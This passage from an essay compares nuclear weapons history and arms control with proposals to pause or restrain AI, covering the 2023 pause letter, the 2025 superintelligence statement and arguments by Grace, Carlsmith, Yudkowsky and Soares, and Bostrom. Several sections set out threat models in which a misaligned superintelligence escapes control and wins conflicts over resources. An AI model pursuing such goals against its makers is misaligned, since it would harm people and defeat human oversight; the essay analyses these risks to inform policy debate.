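Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He had joined to deter Hitler. In his 1985 memoir, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave.

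Security officers produced a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

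Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

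That is Rotblat's own judgement, made forty years later, of colleagues who had chosen differently. Those who hoped to shorten the war with Japan had a moral reason to stay. But whatever his colleagues' motives, the order to keep quiet mattered because it kept any who shared his doubts from learning that he had acted on them. One resignation could not stop the project, but several dozen at once might at least have forced the government to explain what the bomb was now for. Wellerstein argues that its purpose had shifted from deterring a German bomb to striking first against Japan, which had no such weapon, so gradually that many histories miss the change.

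J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave the best-known description of the pull of curiosity. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing the following spring, according to Breaking Energy. At the hearing, he said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb.

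Oppenheimer was explaining why he changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb, which was far more powerful than the atomic bomb. In October 1949 he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build it, partly on moral grounds and partly because the existing design looked poor. President Truman overruled the committee three months later. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that scientists will restrain themselves. But the physics was just as interesting in Germany, and nobody built a bomb there because the state would not pay for it.

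### In what sense the bomb was inevitable

The determinist has a strong case that someone would eventually have built a nuclear weapon. Physicists in at least six countries considered the idea within a few years of the discovery of fission, and it is hard to believe that every government would have turned it down for ever.

The timing of the bomb depended on a decision by American leaders. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Of the countries that investigated a bomb during the war, only the United States, with British help, came close to finishing one. If American leaders had concluded in 1942, as the Germans did, that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, the war would almost certainly have ended without one, and a peacetime government might have taken many years to fund the work. Later bombs are weak evidence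 that other countries would have invented the weapon independently. The Soviet Union made its programme a top priority only after Hiroshima, and its first bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design that spies had supplied.

Producing a bomb by 1945 therefore took a decision as well as the prerequisites, and that decision rested largely on a mistaken belief about a rival.

### From international ownership to a partial test ban

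In March 1946 an American committee with Oppenheimer as its leading scientific adviser proposed putting atomic energy under international control. Its members doubted that inspectors could police countries that ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, since the same plant could supply either power stations or bombs. They wanted an international authority to own all the dangerous facilities, so that inspectors could treat any national enrichment plant as a violation without having to guess its purpose.

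The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. His plan added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first, and the talks failed. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so perhaps no version would have succeeded.

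Talks on banning nuclear tests stalled over inspection too. In March 1962 President Kennedy described a "basic difference" between the American demand for inspections on Soviet soil and the Soviet refusal to allow them, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights from President Kennedy’s Press Conference*. The dispute was about underground tests, because instruments abroad could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. Explosions in the air, in space and under water were much easier to detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban those tests but not underground ones.

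The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from tests, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. The United States carried out more tests after signing it than before. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. In the terms of the earlier table, the treaty was a limit on form, and the negotiators chose a limit that each side could check the other was keeping.

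### States that stopped

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits who may have nuclear weapons. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

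Kennedy had expected far more nuclear powers. In 1960 he warned of "10, 15, or 20 nations" with a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In March 1963 he gave later dates and raised his highest figure to 25, at some point in the 1970s (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012).

| Date | Number Kennedy feared | States that had the bomb |
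|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting Israel and India, which had tested one device |

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kennedy's forecasts were more reasonable than they look in the table, because many countries gained the ability to build a bomb but chose not to. He was also issuing a warning, which may have helped prevent the spread he predicted by winning support for treaties, the opposite of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy.

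*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) finds that by 1968 Sweden could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years. It attributes the decision to stop partly to growing public opposition, conflict with the civilian nuclear programme, American pressure and stronger international norms. Johan Wennstrom, writing in *The Spectator*, also mentions the cost, the danger of a split in the governing Social Democratic party and an American promise of nuclear protection. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968.

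South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six in secret, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction after taking office in 1989. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government wanted to escape international isolation. Some historians add that white leaders did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and admitted two years later that it had built the bombs. Inspectors then checked its production records against the uranium that remained.

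Barnett and colleagues could reply that the American promise gave Sweden a substitute for its own bomb, so Sweden did not really forgo the advantage. That is a fair reply about Sweden and America's allies, and it means some countries' restraint depended on another country keeping the weapon. It does not apply to South Africa, which had no such protector. Renunciation can also be temporary. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and Wennstrom points out that Sweden still has uranium, expertise and old blueprints. Sweden's main obstacle is that it has no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

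### What inspectors can count

Nuclear verification relies on that obstacle. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Power stations usually run on uranium containing 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors cannot determine a government's intentions, but they can detect when that much material is missing by weighing and sampling what a plant holds, comparing the results with its records, and leaving seals and cameras behind.

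The superpowers also chose limits they could check. In 1972 they capped missile launchers, because satellites could photograph silos but could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, choosing a missile and counting the covered objects on its nose to check how many warheads it carried.

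Verification has failed too. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they regularly visited to check the material Iraq had declared. The agency later asked its members to accept visits to undeclared places, though not all have agreed. Even so, the nuclear treaties did better than the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors and did not stop the secret Soviet programme.

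### Arms control in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. President Trump turned down an offer from President Putin to keep observing the central limits while the two countries negotiated, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode from that week, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not talking.

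On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits on arsenals, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The American government wants any new treaty to include China, which has about 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country. SIPRI estimates that even 1,000 warheads would be about a quarter of the American or the Russian stockpile. Trump said that China, when asked to stop building, had asked whether he would cut 2,000 of his own, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A country with fewer warheads has little reason to accept a freeze without compensation, because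 the freeze would preserve its rivals' lead.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that in May the treaty's members ended their third review conference in a row without an agreed text, this time because of a deadlock over Iran. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at the Stockholm institute, told the German broadcaster DW that Sweden's nuclear policy had changed drastically since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and Sweden's entry into NATO. Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke, which makes it harder to recommend that other countries renounce nuclear weapons.

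Still, the world has about 12,200 warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and no country has tested its first bomb since North Korea did in 2006. Restraint lasted for decades and is now weakening because governments have stopped maintaining it. A determinist would expect it to weaken eventually, but decades are long compared with the periods at issue in the dispute over AI.

### The technologies nobody remembers

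Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he reports that countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If ten countries built bombs (the present nine nuclear states and South Africa), about 70% of the programmes ended without one. His other examples include radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

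Maas argues that people underestimate how common such decisions are. People remember terrible new weapons and broken treaties but pay little attention to weapons that nobody built. Many abandoned projects probably left no public record. When a record survives, later readers tend to assume that the idea could never have worked and that the government would have raced ahead if it had seen any chance of success.

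This usefully corrects the lists of simultaneous inventions, which leave out everything that people decided against. But Maas's list has a similar flaw, since nobody knows how many dangerous technologies people considered and then built. Maas also says that many of his list's 160 or so candidates need much more investigation. Some may not be meaningful examples of restraint. The American government, for example, dropped nuclear-powered aircraft partly because they cost too much. The abandoned bomb programmes are his best evidence, because after 1945 nobody could dismiss the weapon as unworkable.

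Nuclear treaties slowed the spread of the bomb and reduced the number of warheads, but only after the United States had built it and used it on two cities. Governments negotiated knowing what it had done to Hiroshima. If the main danger from superintelligence is losing control of the first one, a treaty that follows the first disaster may come too late. The nuclear case therefore gives little support to the idea that countries can agree never to build a technology that would give them a decisive advantage. It is much better evidence that they can limit who has a technology and how far they develop it, even when it works and they want it.

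### Chips and plutonium

The comparison with AI is closest during training, when inspectors could count a developer's chips much as they count centrifuges. The data centres that hold the chips use as much electricity as a town, so few organisations can train in secret on the necessary scale, as with uranium enrichment.

After training, the similarity largely disappears. Anyone who steals or downloads a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with plutonium, and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. A limit on chips would also have to tighten every few years, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Counting chips also does not reveal what they are computing. The committee of 1946 had the same worry about uranium plants and proposed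 international ownership, which would be even harder to get today's AI companies to accept.

The other major difference between nuclear weapons and AI is profit. Only governments bought nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries nuclear electricity in exchange for giving them up. More capable AI models, however, are usually more valuable products. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project would take a long time, with uncertain results and no profit along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weaker or missing in AI. A treaty could still offer the benefits of existing models to countries that agreed not to build stronger ones, but investors as well as military leaders would have to accept it.

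Governments also had more time. They took 18 years after Hiroshima to agree on a partial test ban and another five to produce the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

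## The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Before 2023, even people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom proposed slowing it down. Most tried to work out how to make it safe before somebody built it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), Katja Grace asked why they accepted such a difficult plan and dismissed the more obvious one of slowing down. Grace, who in 2015 had studied the Asilomar conference, thought many of them saw technology as a path the world has to follow, so that leaving it would be futile and extreme.

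She replied that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could. She argued that nobody has a reason to build AI that would probably destroy the world, because it would be useless to its maker, though people might build it by mistake. She then listed technologies that are probably worth a great deal of money but that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

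Progress can also stall when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

Penicillin is a good counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' claim that valuable inventions follow quickly once they are possible. But most of the examples on Grace's list are delays, so the list is better evidence about when people build things than about whether they do. Barnett and colleagues could also exclude many of the examples because they lack a decisive advantage. Some of the delays were probably mistakes. If a strep A vaccine would have worked, a great many people died because of a ban that lasted some thirty years.

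### When a race is worth joining

Grace also questioned the race argument, using some simple games. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building weapons costs one unit, and a player with more weapons than the other takes ten units from them. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a chance that, if anyone builds, a disaster costs both players ten units and leaves nothing to win. With a 50% chance of disaster, one player can expect these results:

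| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best move is now to copy the other player. With these payoffs, that holds when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below that range, building is better whatever the other player does, and above it, holding back is better.

Grace made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on the ten units she assigns to the loss from a disaster. She cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction. That is far below the 45% threshold, so players who believed it would race. But ten units is a small loss to assign to extinction. If the players counted a disaster as a loss of 100 units, the threshold would fall to about 8%. Two governments could therefore face the same situation and choose differently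 because they disagree about how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be.

Grace thinks it is easier to persuade people of the danger than her colleagues assume. She had discussed it with Uber drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist without much trouble. These conversations are weak evidence about governments, but events over the next few years gave her view some support.

### Six months without a stronger model

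On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts should write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The rules should ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

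The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers did not want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market. It cites as precedents the restraints on human cloning, heritable gene editing, eugenics and gain-of-function research (making microbes more dangerous in order to study them), although none of these offered profits on the scale of AI.

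Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also signed. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023. By March 2024, Google and Anthropic had released models that matched or beat GPT-4 on many tests.

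The terms of the letter help to explain why. Its organisers offered developers no way to check on one another, and a company that paused alone would barely have slowed the others. The letter also set the ceiling at the level of OpenAI's newest model, so OpenAI would have had to wait while its competitors caught up. And six months was very little time to write rules that would make such systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, since nobody knew how to do that.

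The failure is therefore good evidence that appealing to competing companies will not stop them, but weak evidence about what a binding rule could do. Opinion inside the companies also changed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress, though not a halt.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

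This time the signatories included people who agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, also signed. So did five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The institute's latest count is more than 134,000 signatures.

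Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement leaves most AI development alone. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, had argued for such a distinction that February in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wrote in Chapter 8 that AGI (artificial general intelligence) "is not inevitable" (Aguirre, 2025). He wants developers to build tools for particular jobs instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and great ability. A regulator would still face the practical problem that developers often do not know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

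The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It does set conditions for ending the prohibition, so in the terms used earlier it is closer to a pause than to a permanent ban. But one of those conditions is public support, which is not a safety measure, so the prohibition would stay if the public refused a design that scientists agreed was safe. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how sure they would have to be.

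Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had made a much less compromising case a month earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, but cannot read in those numbers what it will aim at. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplies energy, only for people to use their intelligence to invent sweeteners that supply none. They expect a superintelligence to end up similarly far from what its makers intended. They argue that it would need resources that people also need, and would win any conflict over them. Engineers could not learn from this failure as they normally do, they say, because nobody would survive it.

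They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor every large collection of AI chips and, as a last resort, destroy data centres that escaped monitoring. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They cite the Second World War as evidence that such an effort is possible, since the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But the Allies were fighting enemies who had already attacked them, while governments would have to make this effort before the disaster, based only on an argument that it was coming.

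Their conclusion depends on the claims that nobody can learn to control a model's goals with anything like present methods, and that smaller failures will not give enough warning to prevent the large one. Other researchers dispute both claims. If either is wrong, alignment research could greatly improve the odds, and a shorter halt might be enough.

### Carlsmith's conditional case

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defends restraint while giving more attention than most of its supporters to how it could go wrong. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies that restraint would affect, but writes in a personal capacity. He names three "security factors" on which safe development depends:

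- safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely
- risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is
- capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it

Restraint matters because safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. Some people oppose slowing down even though they accept that humanity would survive some realistic scenarios only by doing so. Carlsmith says that in those scenarios their position amounts to "our plan is to die".

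A company can restrain itself by "burning a lead", which means using its head start over rivals to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race and do safety research for everyone's benefit, but the remaining companies will go on creating the danger. Carlsmith therefore focuses mostly on restraint that binds several developers at once. He is fairly hopeful about national regulation. He thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to prove its case at least as thoroughly as the builder of an airliner or a nuclear power station, and get a neutral body's approval before going ahead.

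Countries have no such body above them. Carlsmith agrees with Grace that this doesn't mean they have to race. In his hypothetical example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither hurries. You have a strong reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. The advantage your country would gain if people survived may not justify that increase. Like Merton, he warns that a country can cause a race by assuming that its rival will never cooperate.

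#### How much delay is worth having

Even if everyone obeyed, a pause would postpone whatever good safe superintelligence could do. Carlsmith estimates the cost from two background risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly chance of some other catastrophe ending civilisation's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks completely, another year of delay would be worth it as long as it reduced the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, and the higher one to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. (Bostrom, who considers only the second group in his 2026 model, generally favours shorter delays.)

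If a year of safety work reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 18%, the delay is worth it on either standard. But if the chance is already down to 1% and another year would reduce it by only 0.05 percentage points, the delay does more harm than good. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would continue a pause until someone proved AI safe. His objection would also apply to the signatories of the 2025 statement if "broad scientific consensus" meant near-certainty.

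He expects the first years of a pause to pass this test easily, because researchers would do the easiest and most useful work first. That is plausible, but nobody can yet measure how much a year of research reduces the danger. For now, the calculation is more useful for deciding what to find out than for deciding how long a pause should last.

#### How long a pause could hold

Carlsmith is less optimistic about enforcement. Inspectors can count chips, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If the leading developer stopped while progress continued at that rate, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years.

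These figures are rough. Each halving could take from five to fourteen months, so the first project could need between about seventeen months and nearly four years to catch up. Progress would probably slow if fewer people had the computing power to run experiments, though AI systems that do research might speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for a few years, perhaps longer, but probably not for decades. To be sure that nobody anywhere was working on better methods, governments would need a level of surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

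An international system would also have to decide when development could resume. Inside one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator and trust it not to pass them to competitors. An American company would be much less willing to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, and a Chinese company would have the same worry about American staff. If the secrets leaked, they would help the hidden projects that the agreement was meant to prevent. The countries could share everything, but then the leader would give up its advantage.

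Carlsmith worries most that restraint might concentrate power. Governments could merge all frontier AI into a single project, or one country could use overwhelming military strength to stop everyone else. He also thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states. But an unrestrained race could concentrate power too, and the dangers of restraint vary greatly with its form. A national regulator could approve models without owning any, just as aviation regulators approve aircraft without building them.

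He wants governments to build "the brakes" now so that they can use them if the evidence gets worse. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a reason to act soon, because restraint may become much harder while a government waits for conclusive evidence.

### Objections to a pause

Many critics of a pause accept that AI is dangerous but think stopping would waste time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause does not give people the most time when they need it, which is when models are reaching critical levels of ability. It proposes limits on computing power for AI research, which governments could tighten or loosen, and a tax on deploying models above a certain capability. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in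 a worse position. He prefers pacing, but admits that nobody has worked out what it would require in practice.

Another alternative is a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, in which a company promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous before suitable safeguards are ready. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a 2023 essay by an Anthropic researcher, argues that such promises are easier to take seriously than a general halt because they apply only when a model has abilities that could do harm. It suggests starting with the companies and leaving governments to deal with the few that refuse. Until governments act, however, each company judges whether it has kept its own promise.

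Grace acknowledges that safety work may be more useful later, when researchers can study more advanced systems. She replies that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, of which people need to spend only a tiny part well. That isn't very reassuring if only a few thousand people can do the work. Her better reply is that politics can change quickly, as public opinion about the coronavirus did in February 2020, so even a short delay may lead to a longer one. The objection still has force against a six-month halt on an arbitrary date, but less against a plan that specifies what researchers will do and what would justify continuing development.

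A pause might also slow safety research, because researchers learn a great deal from studying the strongest models. The 2023 letter would have let them keep working on existing models, and it asked developers to make those models more reliable and easier to interpret. Carlsmith would go further by reserving computing power for alignment research, including research done by AI systems. But a better understanding of models often helps people make stronger ones.

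Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty by giving up on such research for now. They would use the time to make people more intelligent, hoping that smarter people could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to living brains, which is probably longer than a halt would last. How long a pause must be therefore depends on what it is used for. Carlsmith also points out that greatly enhanced humans might seek power.

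Another objection to a pause is that computing power would pile up. If companies cannot train stronger models but go on buying chips and improving their methods, they can make a sudden jump when the pause ends. AI researchers call this an overhang. At the rate of improvement in methods that Carlsmith cites, the same chips could do the work of eight times as many after two years. People would then have less time to adapt to each new level of ability, and might first meet dangerous behaviour in a much stronger system.

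The risk of an overhang is a serious argument against a badly designed pause. An agreement that also limited chip production would let fewer chips accumulate, and regulators could lift the limits in stages. They could not easily stop methods from improving, so some overhang would probably remain. The worst case would be a pause that collapsed suddenly, which is a reason to plan how a pause will end before starting it.

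Other critics fear that a temporary halt would become permanent. Grace finds this so implausible that she hardly answers it, but her own examples suggest that she should. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about a generation, and she counts nuclear power among the technologies that caution has held back. The rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, loosened within a few years as evidence of safety came in. But those rules came from scientists who wanted to do the research. A regulator who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cures has less reason to relax restrictions.

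Carlsmith takes the danger more seriously and suggests that agreements could expire unless governments renewed them. He thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, but doubts that anyone could prevent it for ever. With so much money and military power at stake, a pause on AI seems more likely to end too early than too late.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a pause that could end quite soon. He would stop AI research and development as early as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to keep China from winning. He is not calling for a permanent stop, though opponents can object that the United States would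 give up part of its lead for talks that might fail.

### The argument that safety makes failure worse

*AI Safety*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, raises a stranger difficulty with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if the onlooker gives it to her, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

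Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a serious failure will happen at some point, defined in one version as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Third, safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. Fourth, people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people should not make AI safer.

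Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety measures might not prevent the failure, because they depend on fallible people and devices and because near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction. AI could help with safety as it grows stronger, but even a brief period in which its power to do harm exceeded its ability to prevent it could be disastrous.

A made-up example shows how demanding this is. Suppose AI without safeguards will certainly fail while it is weak and kill 10,000 people. With safeguards, it won't fail while it is weak, but it may fail once it is strong enough to kill 10 million. The safeguards reduce expected deaths only if the chance of that later failure is below one in a thousand.

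Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle to make people say which premise they reject, and they consider two further replies: people might limit the damage, as a net would for the climber, or look beyond the first failure. The second reply is strong, because developers who carry on after an early accident will be at risk again, with no safeguards from then on. An early failure helps only if it leads people to stop or become more careful, and becoming more careful means adopting the safety measures that the argument is against.

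The argument does not count against a halt for as long as the halt lasts, because a halt keeps the climber at four feet rather than giving her chalk. But someone who wants to pause, improve safety and then continue to superintelligence has to show that the extra time will make failure much less likely, and not just move it to a later and more powerful system.

### What the public wants

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of American adults published in October, found that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was "about right", and 8% said "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the concern crosses party lines. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government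 to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, and 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would accept it once someone had confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled.

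The institute organised the 2025 statement and released the survey with it, so the institute's interpretation of the results needs some care. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The survey does not show that, because a person can want regulation and still want the United States to reach superintelligence first. Nearly three-quarters of the sample supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. Many people must have supported both policies, although they differ. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Support for slowing down therefore looks solid, while support for a halt depends more on the question asked.

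If the spirit of the age is whatever most people want, then the first premise of the case for unrestricted development looks false in the United States. Anyone who also believes that nobody should resist the spirit of the age ought to support slowing AI down. An accelerationist could answer that people reveal the spirit of an age by what they build and buy, which opinion polls miss. But few people build frontier AI or decide how much money goes into it, and the accelerationist would have to explain why those few represent the age better than everyone else.

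These polls cannot settle what people of this age as a whole want, because they cover one country and Krause's definition requires a pattern that extends across several. They also do not prove that slowing down is right, since a majority can be mistaken, as Carlyle's Puritans were about witches. Popular support still matters because elected governments are supposed to consider what voters want when they decide how much risk the public should bear.

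Many people doubt that their wishes will make any difference. In the institute's survey, most Americans expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, although most did not want it without proof of safety. Grace cites a British survey in which people felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or the government, and others thought technology takes its own course. A politician who shares that belief has little reason to offer voters the slowdown they say they want.

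## Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

A government could refuse to slow AI because people will die while they wait for medicine that better AI might provide, which is a better reason than fatalism. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns that reason into a mathematical model. He treats the launch of superintelligence as something people can schedule, so his argument doesn't depend on AI progress being inevitable. He asks which launch date would give the people now alive the most remaining years of life, assuming a successful launch would end most deaths from ageing and a failed one would kill everyone.

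Bostrom's answer favours speed more than his earlier work might suggest. He argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that people must solve what is now called alignment before creating superintelligence.

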